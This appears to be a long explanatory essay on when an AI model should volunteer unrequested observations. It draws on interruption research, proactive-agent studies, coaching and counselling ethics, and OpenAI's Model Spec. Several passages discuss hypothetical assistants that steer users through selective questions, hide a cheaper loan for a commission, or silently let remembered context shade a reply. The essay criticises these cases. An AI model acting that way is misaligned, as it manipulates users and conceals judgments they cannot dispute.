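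The volunteers differed a good deal in which interruption method they preferred. They tended to favour the one they caught diplomats best with, but their ratings of their own skill at handling interruptions did not predict how well they did. If this holds for assistants, developers would learn more by letting users try different settings than by asking them whether they mind being interrupted. However, the shapes meant nothing to the players, who could forget each one as soon as they had matched it, while a remark about someone's partner may occupy them for the rest of the day, even if the assistant timed it well.

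Mediation requires software that can recognise a good moment. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey (2010) looked for *breakpoints*, the boundaries between one unit of activity and the next. For a programmer, switching from editing code to testing it is a fine breakpoint, moving to another file in the same project is a medium one, and leaving the work to choose music is a coarse one. Their earlier experiments had found that people got back to work faster and felt less frustrated when notifications were held until a breakpoint, and that coarser breakpoints helped more. A likely reason is that mental effort dips briefly at these moments.

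One of those experiments, reported in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2005), compared interruptions at moments of predicted low mental workload with interruptions at high-workload and random moments. The low-workload interruptions caused the least delay and annoyance. In such experiments, the researchers knew the tasks in advance and sent the notifications by hand. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) used statistical models to time the notifications instead. The models found breakpoints reasonably well and were worse than expected at distinguishing the types of breakpoint, but waiting for breakpoints still reduced frustration.

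A chat assistant has an easier task in one respect, because it normally writes only after the user has stopped to send a message. But the user may still be in the middle of cooking. The assistant can at least give the cooking time first and mention the stain afterwards. It also has to consider how long the remark will stay useful. Mentioning a hidden fee helps the user much more before they sign the loan form than the next day, so the assistant cannot always wait for a coarse breakpoint.

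### Does it help if the remark is relevant?

A remark about the task seems likely to be less disruptive than one about something else. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) tested this with 48 people, most of them German students, who played a personnel manager answering a backlog of emails. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes by phone or instant message. Some questions were about personnel, such as how many employees were in the department that day, and others were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 people.

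| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale up to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale up to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

The minutes exclude the time spent on the interruptions themselves. Related questions were about as stressful as unrelated ones. People finished the emails faster when someone kept interrupting them, and they made no more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions make up for the lost time by working faster and writing less, and that this makes them more stressed.

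Other experiments have found that interruptions slow people down. Iqbal and Bailey cite work by Bailey and Konstan in which interrupted people took up to 27 per cent longer over a task, made up to twice as many errors and felt up to twice as anxious. The results conflict on speed, but they all show that interruptions strain people. A developer who judged an assistant's remarks only by how quickly users finished their tasks could therefore miss much of the harm. But an assistant that added one remark to an occasional reply would be far less of a burden than the supervisor in Mark and colleagues' experiment, which doesn't show how stress grows with the number of interruptions.

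### Fewer, larger interruptions

Another way to reduce the disruption is to save messages up. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* reports a randomised field experiment in which 237 people received their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who got three batches a day felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones than those who got notifications as usual. They also reported better moods and less stress.

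Silence can also cause problems, because people who receive no notifications can feel cut off, worry that they are failing to reply, and may have to keep checking for messages. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) studied office workers for two weeks, with email notifications switched off for part of the time, to see whether people would leave them off. According to Iqbal and Bailey, users preferred being interrupted by notifications to having to check for new messages themselves.

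Batching remarks into a summary suits those that can wait, such as an observation about how much the user spends on clothes. It may work less well for criticism than for news. Six critical remarks spread over a month might each seem helpful, but the user could feel graded if all six arrived in one Sunday evening summary.

Each unimportant remark also makes people less likely to heed later ones. Hospitals call this *alert fatigue*. Prescribing software warns doctors about possible problems with a drug, and doctors who see many unimportant warnings get used to dismissing them, including the occasional important one.

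The simple threshold leaves out this effect, which is largest where the threshold is low. At a probability of 0.09, an assistant that mentions possible stains will make about ten unwanted remarks for every wanted one. Suppose the user starts skipping half of the remarks but still finds them a nuisance. The average benefit of a wanted remark falls from 20 to 10, and the threshold rises to 2/12, or about 0.17. An assistant that treats every photo as a separate decision will therefore speak too often, even if it does the arithmetic correctly each time.

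### What happened when assistants volunteered

The best-known proactive assistant is Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paperclip that most people called Clippy. It appeared unprompted in Office programs in the late 1990s and offered help with tasks such as writing a letter. Its name became a byword for unwanted help, and designers still use it that way.

*Oops, Not Now* (Li, Maram and colleagues, 2026) tested PEARL, an assistant that helps people with a puzzle game that teaches parallel programming. By default, PEARL commented every time a player added a link to the board, with no minimum gap between comments. Ten people with computing degrees played one level with PEARL and another with a display of other players' solutions. At least five minimised PEARL or stopped using it, and average frustration was higher with PEARL than with the display (56.5 compared with 43.2).

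Four of the ten players named the interruptions as a problem. One complained that PEARL "was telling me the answer before I asked it", and another that it gave feedback "even though you haven't finished your updates", which is a complaint about breakpoints. Li and colleagues report that players rarely objected to the content of the help, and that several who disliked the interruptions valued the same kind of explanation when they sought it out. However, three players found the answers generic or repetitive, and one lost trust in PEARL after reading a comment about a piece that was no longer on the board.

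Puzzles are an unusual case because people play them to work out the answer. Help can make things worse for someone who wanted to solve the puzzle alone, and two players said that unrequested help spoiled the fun. The study was also too small, and the two kinds of help too different, to show how much of the frustration came from the timing.

The results for ProAgent, the smart-glasses system, were much more favourable. Of its 20 users, 85 per cent said they would be willing to use it in daily life. Three-quarters said it wasn't intrusive, and the rest were neutral. But these users were rating help that the system had generated from situations recorded earlier. A bus reminder is less disruptive in a questionnaire than when the user is crossing a road, so the ratings are better evidence about the content of the help than about the interruption.

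ProAgent also shows how many reminders a system can leave out. Its filter holds back reminders when they seem repetitive or the user's focus is elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues removed the filter, the number of reminders nearly doubled, while a combined measure of false alarms and misses hardly changed. Users also disagreed about what was worth mentioning. Some wanted price comparisons for expensive goods but not for cheap ones, and others thought any price comparison felt like advertising. The system could learn from spoken feedback, for example that a user who regularly walks past a certain bus stop does not want its timetable.

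*ChatMuse* (Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to commenting on the user. It is a program for a mixed-reality headset, which shows text over the wearer's view of the room. During a group conversation, the program privately suggests things to say and gives hints about body language. In a study of 18 people in six groups, one member of each group wore the headset. Most wearers found the suggestions helpful, and all six groups shared speaking time more evenly with the full version of ChatMuse than when the wearer had the headset but no suggestions.

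ChatMuse offered support about 90 per cent of the times it checked whether to, a rate almost as high as PEARL's. Some wearers received support they didn't need, one thought the messages changed too often, and another worried when none came. The situation probably explains the difference in reception more than the rate does. ChatMuse's wearers had put on a device meant to help them talk, and they could glance at a suggestion and ignore it. Many were discussing subjects they knew little about, while PEARL's players were enjoying a problem they wanted to solve.

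Even optional suggestions can feel like instructions. In an earlier trial of the idea, one participant told Zhou and colleagues that "even though I know they're just suggestions, I feel pressure to respond". Some of the other people in the conversations found the wearer less genuine, or artificial when changing the subject. The threshold counts only benefits and harms to the user, so it would need another term for effects on people like these, and on the partner in the birthday message.

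### Putting numbers on benefit and cost

These systems mostly volunteered help or facts. A user can glance at an unneeded bus time and move on, but an unneeded "your partner is controlling" could damage their trust in the assistant or in the partner. The experiments on agents and notifications are therefore most informative about remarks with a small C, and less informative about B in general. Gross and von Kalben (2023) observe that earlier reviews of interruption research concentrated on the harms, so the benefits have had less attention.

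The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C, which people may be able to estimate even if they can't put a number on B or C. A developer could ask users how many unneeded remarks about their clothes they would put up with to hear one they needed. An answer of ten gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 0.09, as in the stain example. Horvitz similarly let LookOut's users set either the utilities or the thresholds themselves.

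The same calculation can be reversed to show how a threshold weighs false alarms against misses. A developer who sets a threshold of 0.9 for remarks about weight is in effect treating a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss. A complete ban on a subject amounts to a threshold of 1, which implies that a wanted remark is worth nothing or that an unwanted one does unlimited harm. A ban can still be sensible if the assistant's estimates of p are too poor to use.

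Watching what users do is a less reliable way to estimate the ratio. A user who closes a message about a stain without replying may be annoyed, or may have gone to change their shirt. The effect of the birthday message could take much longer to become clear. A user who angrily rejects a remark about their partner might be grateful for it a year later, or might have stopped confiding in the assistant about a relationship that was fine. The developer would see the same angry reply in both cases.

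## How do coaches and counsellors decide whether to offer an opinion?

Coaches and counsellors often don't know whether a client wants to hear something, but they can learn a lot by asking at the start what the client wants to work on. Their professional rules allow them to offer an evaluation only if the client consents and the evaluation relates to the client's own goals. An assistant will find both conditions harder to meet, because its user may have asked only for help with a form.

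### The coaching agreement

The International Coaching Federation, or ICF, awards credentials to coaches and holds them to a code of ethics. The current version took effect on 1 April 2025, and a coach who breaks it can lose their credential.

Under the code, a coach and client must make an agreement before coaching begins. ICF's *Insights and Considerations for Ethics* (2025), a commentary on the code, explains that the coach first describes what coaching is. They then agree on their roles and responsibilities, confidentiality and fees. The client can end the relationship at any time and for any reason, subject to the terms of the agreement.

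*Core Competencies* (ICF, 2025) lists what coaches should be able to do. Coach and client agree on what is appropriate in the relationship and set overall goals. For each session, they identify what the client wants and how they will measure success. The coach keeps to that direction unless the client indicates otherwise, and revisits the agreement when necessary. Clients remain responsible for their own choices.

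A coach can usually evaluate something by a standard the client chose. If a client wants a promotion but keeps turning down chances to give presentations, the coach can point out the conflict without deciding whether promotions are worth having. The test for a warranted remark also keeps to the person's own values.

### Sharing an observation

The International Coaching Federation's (ICF) competencies include challenging the client, which ICF describes as disrupting habitual patterns and assumptions. Coaches may also share "observations, knowledge, and feelings, without attachment" if these could give the client new insights. *Without attachment* means without being overly invested in a particular outcome.

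The word "knowledge" is new in the 2025 version. O'Shea, Abner and Lake (2025), in *Global Coaching Insights*, explain that a coach should offer knowledge only occasionally and with permission, and the client decides what is useful. They rule out encouraging the client to do something or arguing for it because it works for most people. By this standard, a coach could tell the boat buyer what mooring usually costs, but not that they should wait because most buyers regret the purchase.

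Attachment to an outcome is a state of mind, so it is hard to check in a coach and harder in a program. One practical sign is repetition. If a client shrugs off a remark about mooring fees and the coach brings them up again in the next two sessions, the coach probably cares about the outcome. An assistant could make a remark once and then drop it, unless the user returns to the subject or the facts change.

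ICF based these revisions on a 14-month study involving nearly 3,000 coaches. The study is good evidence of what coaches do and what they think their work requires, but it did not measure whether clients do better when coaches hold back advice.

### Standards for AI coaches

ICF's *Artificial Intelligence Coaching Framework and Standards* (2024) applies similar principles to software. An AI coach must disclose that it is not human and ask the client to opt in before coaching starts. It must also get the client's assent before most new kinds of use. This last rule would help keep an assistant from relying too long on a new user's general yes. An assistant that moved from the loan form to the user's household budget, for example, would have to ask again.

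The standards describe a good AI coach as "mostly non-directive", but they also require it to give regular feedback. At the advanced level, it should volunteer praise that is accurate, honest and pleasantly surprising. This praise is also an unrequested judgment, and once users expect it, they can read silence as criticism. A user whose assistant has praised four outfits will notice when it doesn't mention the fifth. Honest praise doesn't solve this problem, because the more a user trusts the praise, the more they can infer from its absence.

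The standards are voluntary. Companies can certify their own systems and choose which of the requirements to meet.

### Elicit, provide, elicit

Coaching clients usually arrive with a goal, while counsellors often see people who haven't decided to change, or who came because a court or an employer sent them. *Motivational interviewing* is a counselling method for such cases. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* defines it as "a particular way of talking to people about change and growth" that strengthens their own motivation. The counsellor tries to draw out *change talk*, anything the client says in favour of changing, and to avoid encouraging *sustain talk*, anything in favour of staying the same. According to *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown*, a review of research on short counselling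 sessions about drinking, the method's central idea is that people are more easily persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

This creates a difficulty when the counsellor knows something the client doesn't. The usual solution is *elicit, provide, elicit*: the counsellor asks what the client already knows, gives the information, and asks what the client makes of it. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) gives examples that combine into a short conversation with a pregnant woman. The counsellor begins, "What do you already know about drinking during pregnancy?" The woman says she knows it's better not to drink. The counsellor confirms this, adds that the recommendation is to avoid alcohol completely, and asks, "What do you make of this information?" She might reply that she had assumed a glass of wine at weekends was fine.

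The opening question shows whether the woman is missing any information worth giving her. The closing question leaves the evaluation to her. The counsellor never calls her drinking irresponsible, though she may reach that conclusion herself.

An assistant could do the same with the boat loan. It could ask which running costs the buyer has budgeted for, mention that the figures leave out mooring and insurance, and ask how those costs fit the buyer's plans. If the buyer's first answer covers both costs, the assistant has nothing to add. The method works much less well for the stained shirt, because it would be strange to ask someone what they already know about their shirt.

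### Persuading with permission

The MITI, a manual by Moyers and colleagues, measures how well counsellors practise motivational interviewing. A coder listens to a random 20-minute stretch of a recorded session, gives four overall scores from 1 to 5, and counts certain kinds of remark. One kind, *persuade*, covers open attempts to change the client's opinions or behaviour with arguments, facts or personal stories. It also covers advice given without emphasising that the client is free to ignore it.

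The coder records *persuade with permission* instead if any of these conditions holds:

- The client asked for the counsellor's opinion.
- The counsellor asked whether they could give it.
- The counsellor worded the advice so that the client could easily dismiss it.

Permission can last for several minutes, but it may lapse if the counsellor changes the subject, becomes more directive or starts prescribing a plan. Small changes in wording can also change the code, as in these examples adapted from the manual.

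| Counsellor's remark | Code |
|---|---|
| Cardiac rehab is the best choice for most people in your situation. | Giving information |
| Cardiac rehab is the best choice for you. | Persuade |
| Cardiac rehab would be best for you. What do you think of that option? | Persuade with permission |
| You have about 18 drinks a week, far more than a social drinker. | Confront |

*Confront* covers arguing, criticising, shaming and warning. Only persuading without permission and confronting count against the counsellor.

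A patient may hear little difference between the first two remarks, since most people can work out that they belong to "most people in your situation". The third remark shows that the manual's idea of permission includes more than asking first. The counsellor gives the opinion and then invites a response, so the patient can reject the advice but can't avoid hearing it. This avoids the delay and awkwardness of a separate question. It probably protects what the boat buyer cares about most, the freedom to buy the boat anyway. It does less to protect someone who would be hurt just by hearing an opinion of their body or their partner.

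The manual also defines what to count more precisely than how much is too much. It sets no limit on how many times a competent counsellor may persuade without permission. Its thresholds for the other measures come from expert opinion, as *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of motivational interviewing by vets, also points out.

### Does it make a difference?

If the theory is right, counsellors who follow the method should hear more change talk and less sustain talk, and their clients should then be more likely to change. Magill, Apodaca, Borsari and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings of the 14th annual conference of INEBRIA*, describe a meta-analysis that tested this across 36 studies with 3,025 participants. *Dairy veterinarians' skills in motivational interviewing are linked to client verbal behavior* reports that the meta-analysis found skilled counsellors heard more change talk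 but also more sustain talk.

*Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication Adherence in People with HIV* gives a fuller summary, apparently of the same meta-analysis. Recommended methods had a large correlation with change talk and a medium to large one with sustain talk. A common convention calls a correlation of 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. One likely reason for both is that a counsellor who asks more questions gets more answers of every kind. Comparing proportions avoids this problem, and the correlation between the proportion of recommended methods and the proportion of change talk was small.

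Advising, confronting and directing clients were associated with more sustain talk (arguments for staying the same) but not with more change talk (arguments for changing). Clients who produced more sustain talk had slightly worse outcomes. The amount of change talk did not predict whether people changed, but its share of the conversation did.

These correlations fit the idea that unrequested advice makes people more resistant to change, but they don't establish it. A client who keeps defending their drinking may provoke the counsellor into arguing, which would produce the same correlation. Sustain talk may also predict a bad outcome without causing it, because people who say they won't stop drinking are often right. The review of brief alcohol interventions describes 54 recorded sessions with homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs and were not seeking treatment. The adolescents said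 they didn't want to change, or couldn't, only about once every eight minutes, but these statements strongly predicted less abstinence one and three months later.

Some researchers have looked at what clients say immediately after each remark, which gives somewhat better evidence about causes. In an analysis of 97 emergency department sessions described in the same review, only the recommended behaviours made change talk significantly more likely to come next. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* found less support for the theory in 66 sessions with patients who had schizophrenia. When the therapist affirmed the patient or emphasised their control, a neutral statement followed nine times out of ten. The direction of the therapist's questions seemed to matter more. After questions that leaned towards not taking the medication,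 58 per cent of replies were sustain talk and 8 per cent were change talk.

Motivational interviewing as a whole appears to help people who misuse alcohol or drugs, with small to moderate effects that vary between studies. But counsellors who ask permission also tend to listen well and ask good questions, and these studies don't show how much of the benefit comes from each. The experiments in *Advise with Permission?* are more direct evidence about asking permission.

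### Two weeks with a coach-like agent

In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when a program acts as a coach. For 14 weekdays in October 2024, 12 graduate students used PITCH, a chatbot built on GPT-4. It messaged them each morning to ask about their plans and each evening to ask how the day had gone. It also made suggestions, such as taking five-minute breaks.

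The students' consent was about as clear as it could be. They had volunteered because they were interested in a productivity agent, they knew what it was for, and they chose when it messaged them. Ten of the 12 took up at least one suggestion, sometimes after negotiating. For example, one student couldn't fit a suggestion into their schedule and accepted an alternative.

Even so, the students often left PITCH's messages unanswered. Abbas and colleagues sorted the students' behaviour into 17 categories and calculated each one's average share of a conversation. Ignoring a message that clearly called for a reply was the most common, at 24.0 per cent, while accepting a suggestion made up 8.6 per cent. The second figure is low partly because much of each conversation was about plans and progress and gave the students nothing to accept. One student explained that they were in the middle of a class,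 and another told PITCH that breaks distracted them more than they helped. Abbas and colleagues also found that PITCH could be rigid, replied too early and promised too much.

The study had no group without PITCH, so it can't show whether the check-ins made anyone more productive. Eleven of the 12 students were computer scientists, who may be unusually comfortable with chatbots. Still, the study suggests that people can agree to have a coach without wanting every message it sends. It also suggests that they feel free to ignore a program when ignoring a human coach would be rude, which should make an unneeded remark less of a burden.

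### What carries over to an assistant?

A coaching client has agreed to be challenged. Someone who wants help with a loan form has agreed to much less, and a developer can't reasonably treat opening an account as consent to comments on the user's purchases. For a larger project, the assistant could propose an agreement, for example by asking a user who is planning a career change whether they want it to challenge the plan, but for a question about cooking times, reaching an agreement would take longer than the task.

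An assistant can more easily adopt the coach's practice of referring to the client's own goals. If the boat buyer said last month that they were saving for a house deposit, the assistant can point out that the repayments would use up most of those savings. The buyer may still prefer the boat. However, people often abandon goals without telling the assistant, and few would want it to hold them to every resolution they once mentioned. A coach would check at the start of the session whether a goal still applies, and an assistant can ask, "You mentioned saving for a deposit. Is that still the plan?" With the birthday message, the assistant has less information to use because the user's only stated goal is to write something nice.

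Silence is also less risky in coaching. A coach who holds back a doubt can raise it next week, when the client may have reached it unaided, but the boat buyer might sign this afternoon. Counsellors sometimes raise a subject themselves. In one of the manual's examples, the counsellor asks to talk about smoking and admits that the client didn't come for that. Doctors must also decide whether to mention a patient's weight.

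Another drawback of motivational interviewing for an assistant is that it isn't neutral. The counsellor has a goal, such as less drinking, and steers the conversation towards it. Moyers and colleagues warn that their manual is of limited use when the counsellor doesn't want to influence the client in any particular direction. Few people would object to steering someone away from cigarettes, but there is no similar agreement that people shouldn't buy boats. By asking only about costs, an assistant could talk the buyer out of the boat without ever stating an opinion. Saying "I think this loan is expensive" would be more honest, because the buyer could see the judgment and argue with it. If the assistant does use questions, it should also ask what the buyer hopes to get from owning the boat.

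### When danger is serious

Some things are too important for a coach to need permission to say them. ICF's code requires coach and client to agree in advance on what the coach may have to disclose to the authorities, such as illegal activity, information that a court demands, or an imminent or likely danger to the client or someone else. The commentary adds that many countries require people to report the abuse or neglect of a child. It also makes the coach responsible for making sure the client knows when the coach must break confidentiality.

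These rules are about telling outsiders, so they support giving the client an opinion only indirectly. Going to the police behind a client's back is much more drastic than telling the client "I'm worried about your safety", so a danger serious enough to justify the first should also justify the second, whether or not the client asked. Such a remark needs very little justification. An assistant could also copy the practice of announcing the exception beforehand, so that users know which subjects it will raise without being asked.

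ICF's standards for AI coaches are more modest. A basic system must warn clients that it isn't meant for mental health problems and tell them where to find help. An advanced one must look for signs of risk and, if it finds any, explain the limits of what it can do. The client hasn't asked for that explanation, but it is mainly about the system and contains little judgment of the client.

In the birthday case, reading the user's phone is not a credible threat, so the exception for danger doesn't apply on that fact alone. The partner's behaviour could still be a sign of something worse, and health services have methods of screening for partner violence. If the user also mentioned that the partner had threatened to hurt them, the assistant should raise the threat, even though the user asked only for a birthday message.

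## What do developers' published rules say?

A developer has to decide in advance, for millions of people, which subjects are open, whereas a coach can agree this with each client. Some developers publish their decisions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its own in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

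The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's document on how it wants its models to behave has a rule about unprompted personal comments. OpenAI reorganised the whole document on 29 October 2026. With both versions, the company acknowledged that its models did not yet fully behave as described.

### The rule on personal comments

In the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI instructs the assistant to refrain from "personal observations or comments about the user that were not solicited". Three examples follow, each with a good reply and a bad one:

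- *Weather:* A user asks about the day's weather. The bad reply calls it a beautiful day, "perfect for someone with your sense of style".
- *Homework:* A user wants help with an algebra problem while a television is on in the background. The bad reply suggests turning it off before they talk about the problem.
- *Dinner:* A user on video, wearing traditional clothes, asks for recipes. The bad reply suggests dishes from the culture that the assistant infers from the clothes.

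OpenAI calls the first reply an incongruous personal reference, the second a presumptuous judgment, and the third presumptuous and potentially offensive.

The rule is broader than a ban on unrequested judgments because it also covers plain observations. "Your shirt has a stain" would break it even if the remark implied no judgment. The rule also covers praise, as the weather example shows. It is narrower in another way, because it applies only to comments about the user. It would not cover "Your partner is controlling", though many users would take that personally.

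The homework example is the most informative of the three because the television is relevant to the task. Noise could be the reason the algebra is going badly, so a remark evidently isn't acceptable just because it's relevant. But the bad reply also guesses that the user can't concentrate, tells them what to do, and delays the help they asked for. Because it combines all these faults, the example doesn't show whether OpenAI would accept a reply that explained the algebra first and then mentioned that the television was making the user hard to hear.

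Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI asks the assistant to sound like a colleague rather than a close personal friend, and not to assume familiarity. This fits the rule in most cases, since a colleague has less standing than a friend to comment on someone's life. It fits the stain case less well, because a considerate colleague who knew about the interview would probably mention the stain, which the rule, taken literally, would forbid.

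### How strong is a guideline?

OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. It also assigns levels to instructions from users and from developers, which here means the companies that build products on OpenAI's models.

| Level | What can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing | The assistant may politely push back against a request |
| System | Messages from OpenAI | Obey the law |
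| Developer | Explicit instructions from a developer | Give financial information without definitive advice |
| User | Explicit instructions from a user or developer | Present information from an objective point of view |
| Guideline | Explicit instructions, or context alone | Avoid unprompted personal comments |

The rule on personal comments is a guideline, the weakest level of rule. Context, which OpenAI says includes background knowledge and the user's history, can override it without an instruction from anyone. In OpenAI's example, asking the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it puts as many rules as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic. When it announced an earlier version of the Spec in February 2025, OpenAI described most of it as guidelines that users and developers could override.

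The assistant may therefore mention the stain if the context supports it, but it is harder to say how much context is enough. The request for a realistic pirate directly calls for the swearing that the guideline discourages. The recipe question doesn't call for a remark about a shirt, although the user gave the assistant a reason to make one by mentioning an interview. A root-level rule helps here because it requires the assistant to consider the user's "plausible implicit goals" when it interprets a request, and these surely include looking presentable at the interview.

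Even if the user never mentioned an interview, an assistant could conclude that it can set the guideline aside whenever it sees a stain. OpenAI also tells the assistant to assume that users have the preferences of an average, reasonable person, and in the experiments by Abi-Esber and colleagues, the average person wanted to hear about problems like stains. On that reading, the guideline would apply in very few cases. OpenAI presumably intends something stricter, but it has set no minimum for how specific the context must be.

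Developers can override the guideline too. A styling app's developer could tell the assistant to comment on every outfit. Developers can also require silence. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells the assistant not to bring up other shops or their products, and OpenAI treats following this instruction as correct. By the same logic, a boat dealer could tell its assistant not to mention cheaper lenders, and a customer applying for a loan might never know.

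### Rules that favour speaking

Other parts of the same document give the assistant reasons to volunteer something. One is a ban on misleading people by omission. In OpenAI's example, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The assistant should give the distance in kilometres and mention that it can't use miles, because leaving that out counts as misleading the user.

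This principle applies to some silences but not others. If the boat buyer writes "since there are no fees" and the contract includes one, an assistant that fills in the form without comment comes close to confirming the mistake. If the assistant tells the user who photographed a recipe about cooking times but doesn't mention the stain on their shirt, it may be unhelpful but is hardly dishonest, because the answer gives them no false belief about the shirt.

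OpenAI also wants the assistant to note briefly when a request conflicts with the user's long-term goals, and then to respect the user's decision. It compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request runs against the user's best interests "as reasonably inferred from the context". This could support a comment on the boat loan if the user has said they are saving for a house.

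Without such a statement, the assistant has much less to go on. OpenAI tells it to presume that users have a weak preference for "self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth", and human flourishing. A person could flourish by owning a boat or by staying out of debt, so the presumption doesn't settle whether to comment. OpenAI also warns against strong assumptions about users' goals. In its example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the bad reply opens with ethical questions, while the good one helps with the plan and notes that the industry is heavily regulated.

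OpenAI's ban on steering can count for or against volunteering a remark. It forbids the assistant to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and its examples of steering include manipulation, selective emphasis and the concealment of relevant facts. An assistant that keeps raising mooring fees because it disapproves of buying boats would break this rule. So would one that hid a cheaper loan because the expensive one earned the assistant's provider a commission. But the rule depends on motive, so it doesn't cover an assistant that leaves out a fee from misplaced tact, even though the omission costs the buyer just as much as deliberate concealment would.

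### Does the document rank these rules?

The levels of authority settle some conflicts in principle. OpenAI puts the passage about pushing back at root level and the rule on personal comments at the lowest level, so pushing back should take precedence if the two conflict. However, the passage says only that the assistant "may" push back, so an assistant that never does breaks neither rule.

The two rules also apply to different remarks. The rule on pushing back concerns requests, so it covers the boat loan, where the request itself may be a mistake. It doesn't cover the stain, because nothing is wrong with asking how long a dish takes. Neither rule clearly covers the birthday message, because a comment on the partner isn't about the user and writing a kind message doesn't clearly harm anyone. In OpenAI's rules and examples about relationships, including one on a possible break-up, the users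 raise the problem themselves.

If two root-level principles conflict, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction. This works well for an agent that is about to delete files. In a conversation, it is less clear which option is inaction. An assistant that fills in the form without commenting on the loan is still helping the purchase go through, even though leaving out the comment seems like doing nothing.

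Rules at the same level can also conflict. Under another guideline, the assistant should be warm and leave users feeling energised, which a compliment on someone's style might achieve. OpenAI's general advice for such conflicts is to consider the overall purpose of the situation, which leaves the decision to the assistant's judgment. However, the weather example shows that the assistant should leave out the compliment in this case.

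### The revision of October 2026

*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains OpenAI's new version, which groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI added default rules on both values and removed most of its detailed style guidance.

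The rule on personal comments could easily have been part of the style guidance OpenAI retired. In the 2025 version it appeared alongside guidelines on warmth, professionalism and condescension. OpenAI also seems to have interpreted "style" broadly. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the two versions and objects that the company treated sections on loving humanity and being curious as style guidance and largely removed them. But OpenAI retired most of its style guidance, not all of it, and published accounts of the revision don't establish what happened to the personal-comments rule. OpenAI may have cut it, kept it, or absorbed it into the new default on social norms.

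A general instruction to follow social norms would be more flexible than a list of forbidden comments, but harder to apply, because what people do often differs from what they would like others to do. For example, hardly anyone told the researcher about the mark on her face, though people in her position generally want to know. An assistant told to follow social norms could therefore justify either mentioning the mark or staying silent.

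The revision does include a new section on context, which bears on remarks drawn from old conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, quotes the central principle that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". The model should weigh how useful the context is against the risk that it is out of date, misunderstood or unsuitable for the audience. For example, if a user once mentioned her pregnancy, the model must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues. The model should also distinguish between what a user said and what it inferred.

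These principles apply well to the birthday message. The user said, perhaps months ago, that their partner reads their phone. The assistant would be inferring that the partner is controlling. It could still comment, but it would need a better reason than having the information stored.

Mowshowitz summarises another part of the guidance as advice to work context into replies silently or naturally where possible. This creates a problem when the context supports a judgment. An assistant might remember the phone and write a slightly less warm birthday verse without saying why. The user would then be affected by an opinion they never heard and couldn't dispute. KIberblick reports that the model should answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately, but this is only a partial safeguard because the user would have to suspect something before asking.

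### How far should the assistant look past the request?

The new text also describes more fully how the assistant should interpret what people want. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI asks the model to consider how a person might react to relevant facts, to consequences they had missed, or to a chance to "think more deliberately". The model may raise such points where appropriate, for instance when someone is about to send an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user might decide as the user's actual decision.

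The first two items fit the test for a warranted remark because both supply missing information. With the third, the new Spec can also allow a remark that only urges someone to think again, which the test doesn't warrant. A boat buyer, for example, may know every figure and still choose differently after a week's thought. This gives the assistant more room to help people who are acting in haste, but also more room for error, because it is easier to check whether someone has overlooked a fee than whether they have thought hard enough.

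In the same passage, OpenAI warns against paternalism, in which a model privately decides what someone "really" wants and replaces their judgment with its own. Mowshowitz summarises the company's position as warning people who are being foolish, then letting them go ahead. The new version changes this position less than its reorganisation suggests, and Mowshowitz judges the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

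Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, adds that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This bars false praise for the boat but doesn't require criticism, since an assistant can fill in the form without offering either.

### The missing hard cases

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several reasons support the same reply. Such examples don't teach the model or a human reader what to do when the reasons conflict. The homework example in the older version has the same weakness, since the bad reply would violate almost any principle of good manners.

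An example with a close call would be more useful. OpenAI could describe two users who send the same photo of a recipe, with their stained shirt visible in it, where only one user mentions an interview. If OpenAI wanted the assistant to point out the stain only to that user, readers would learn that the interview made the difference. A second pair could keep the interview and replace the stain with the user's weight. A company might avoid publishing examples like these because each would offend somebody and journalists could quote them out of context. But users will bring these cases to the assistant whether or not OpenAI publishes an answer.

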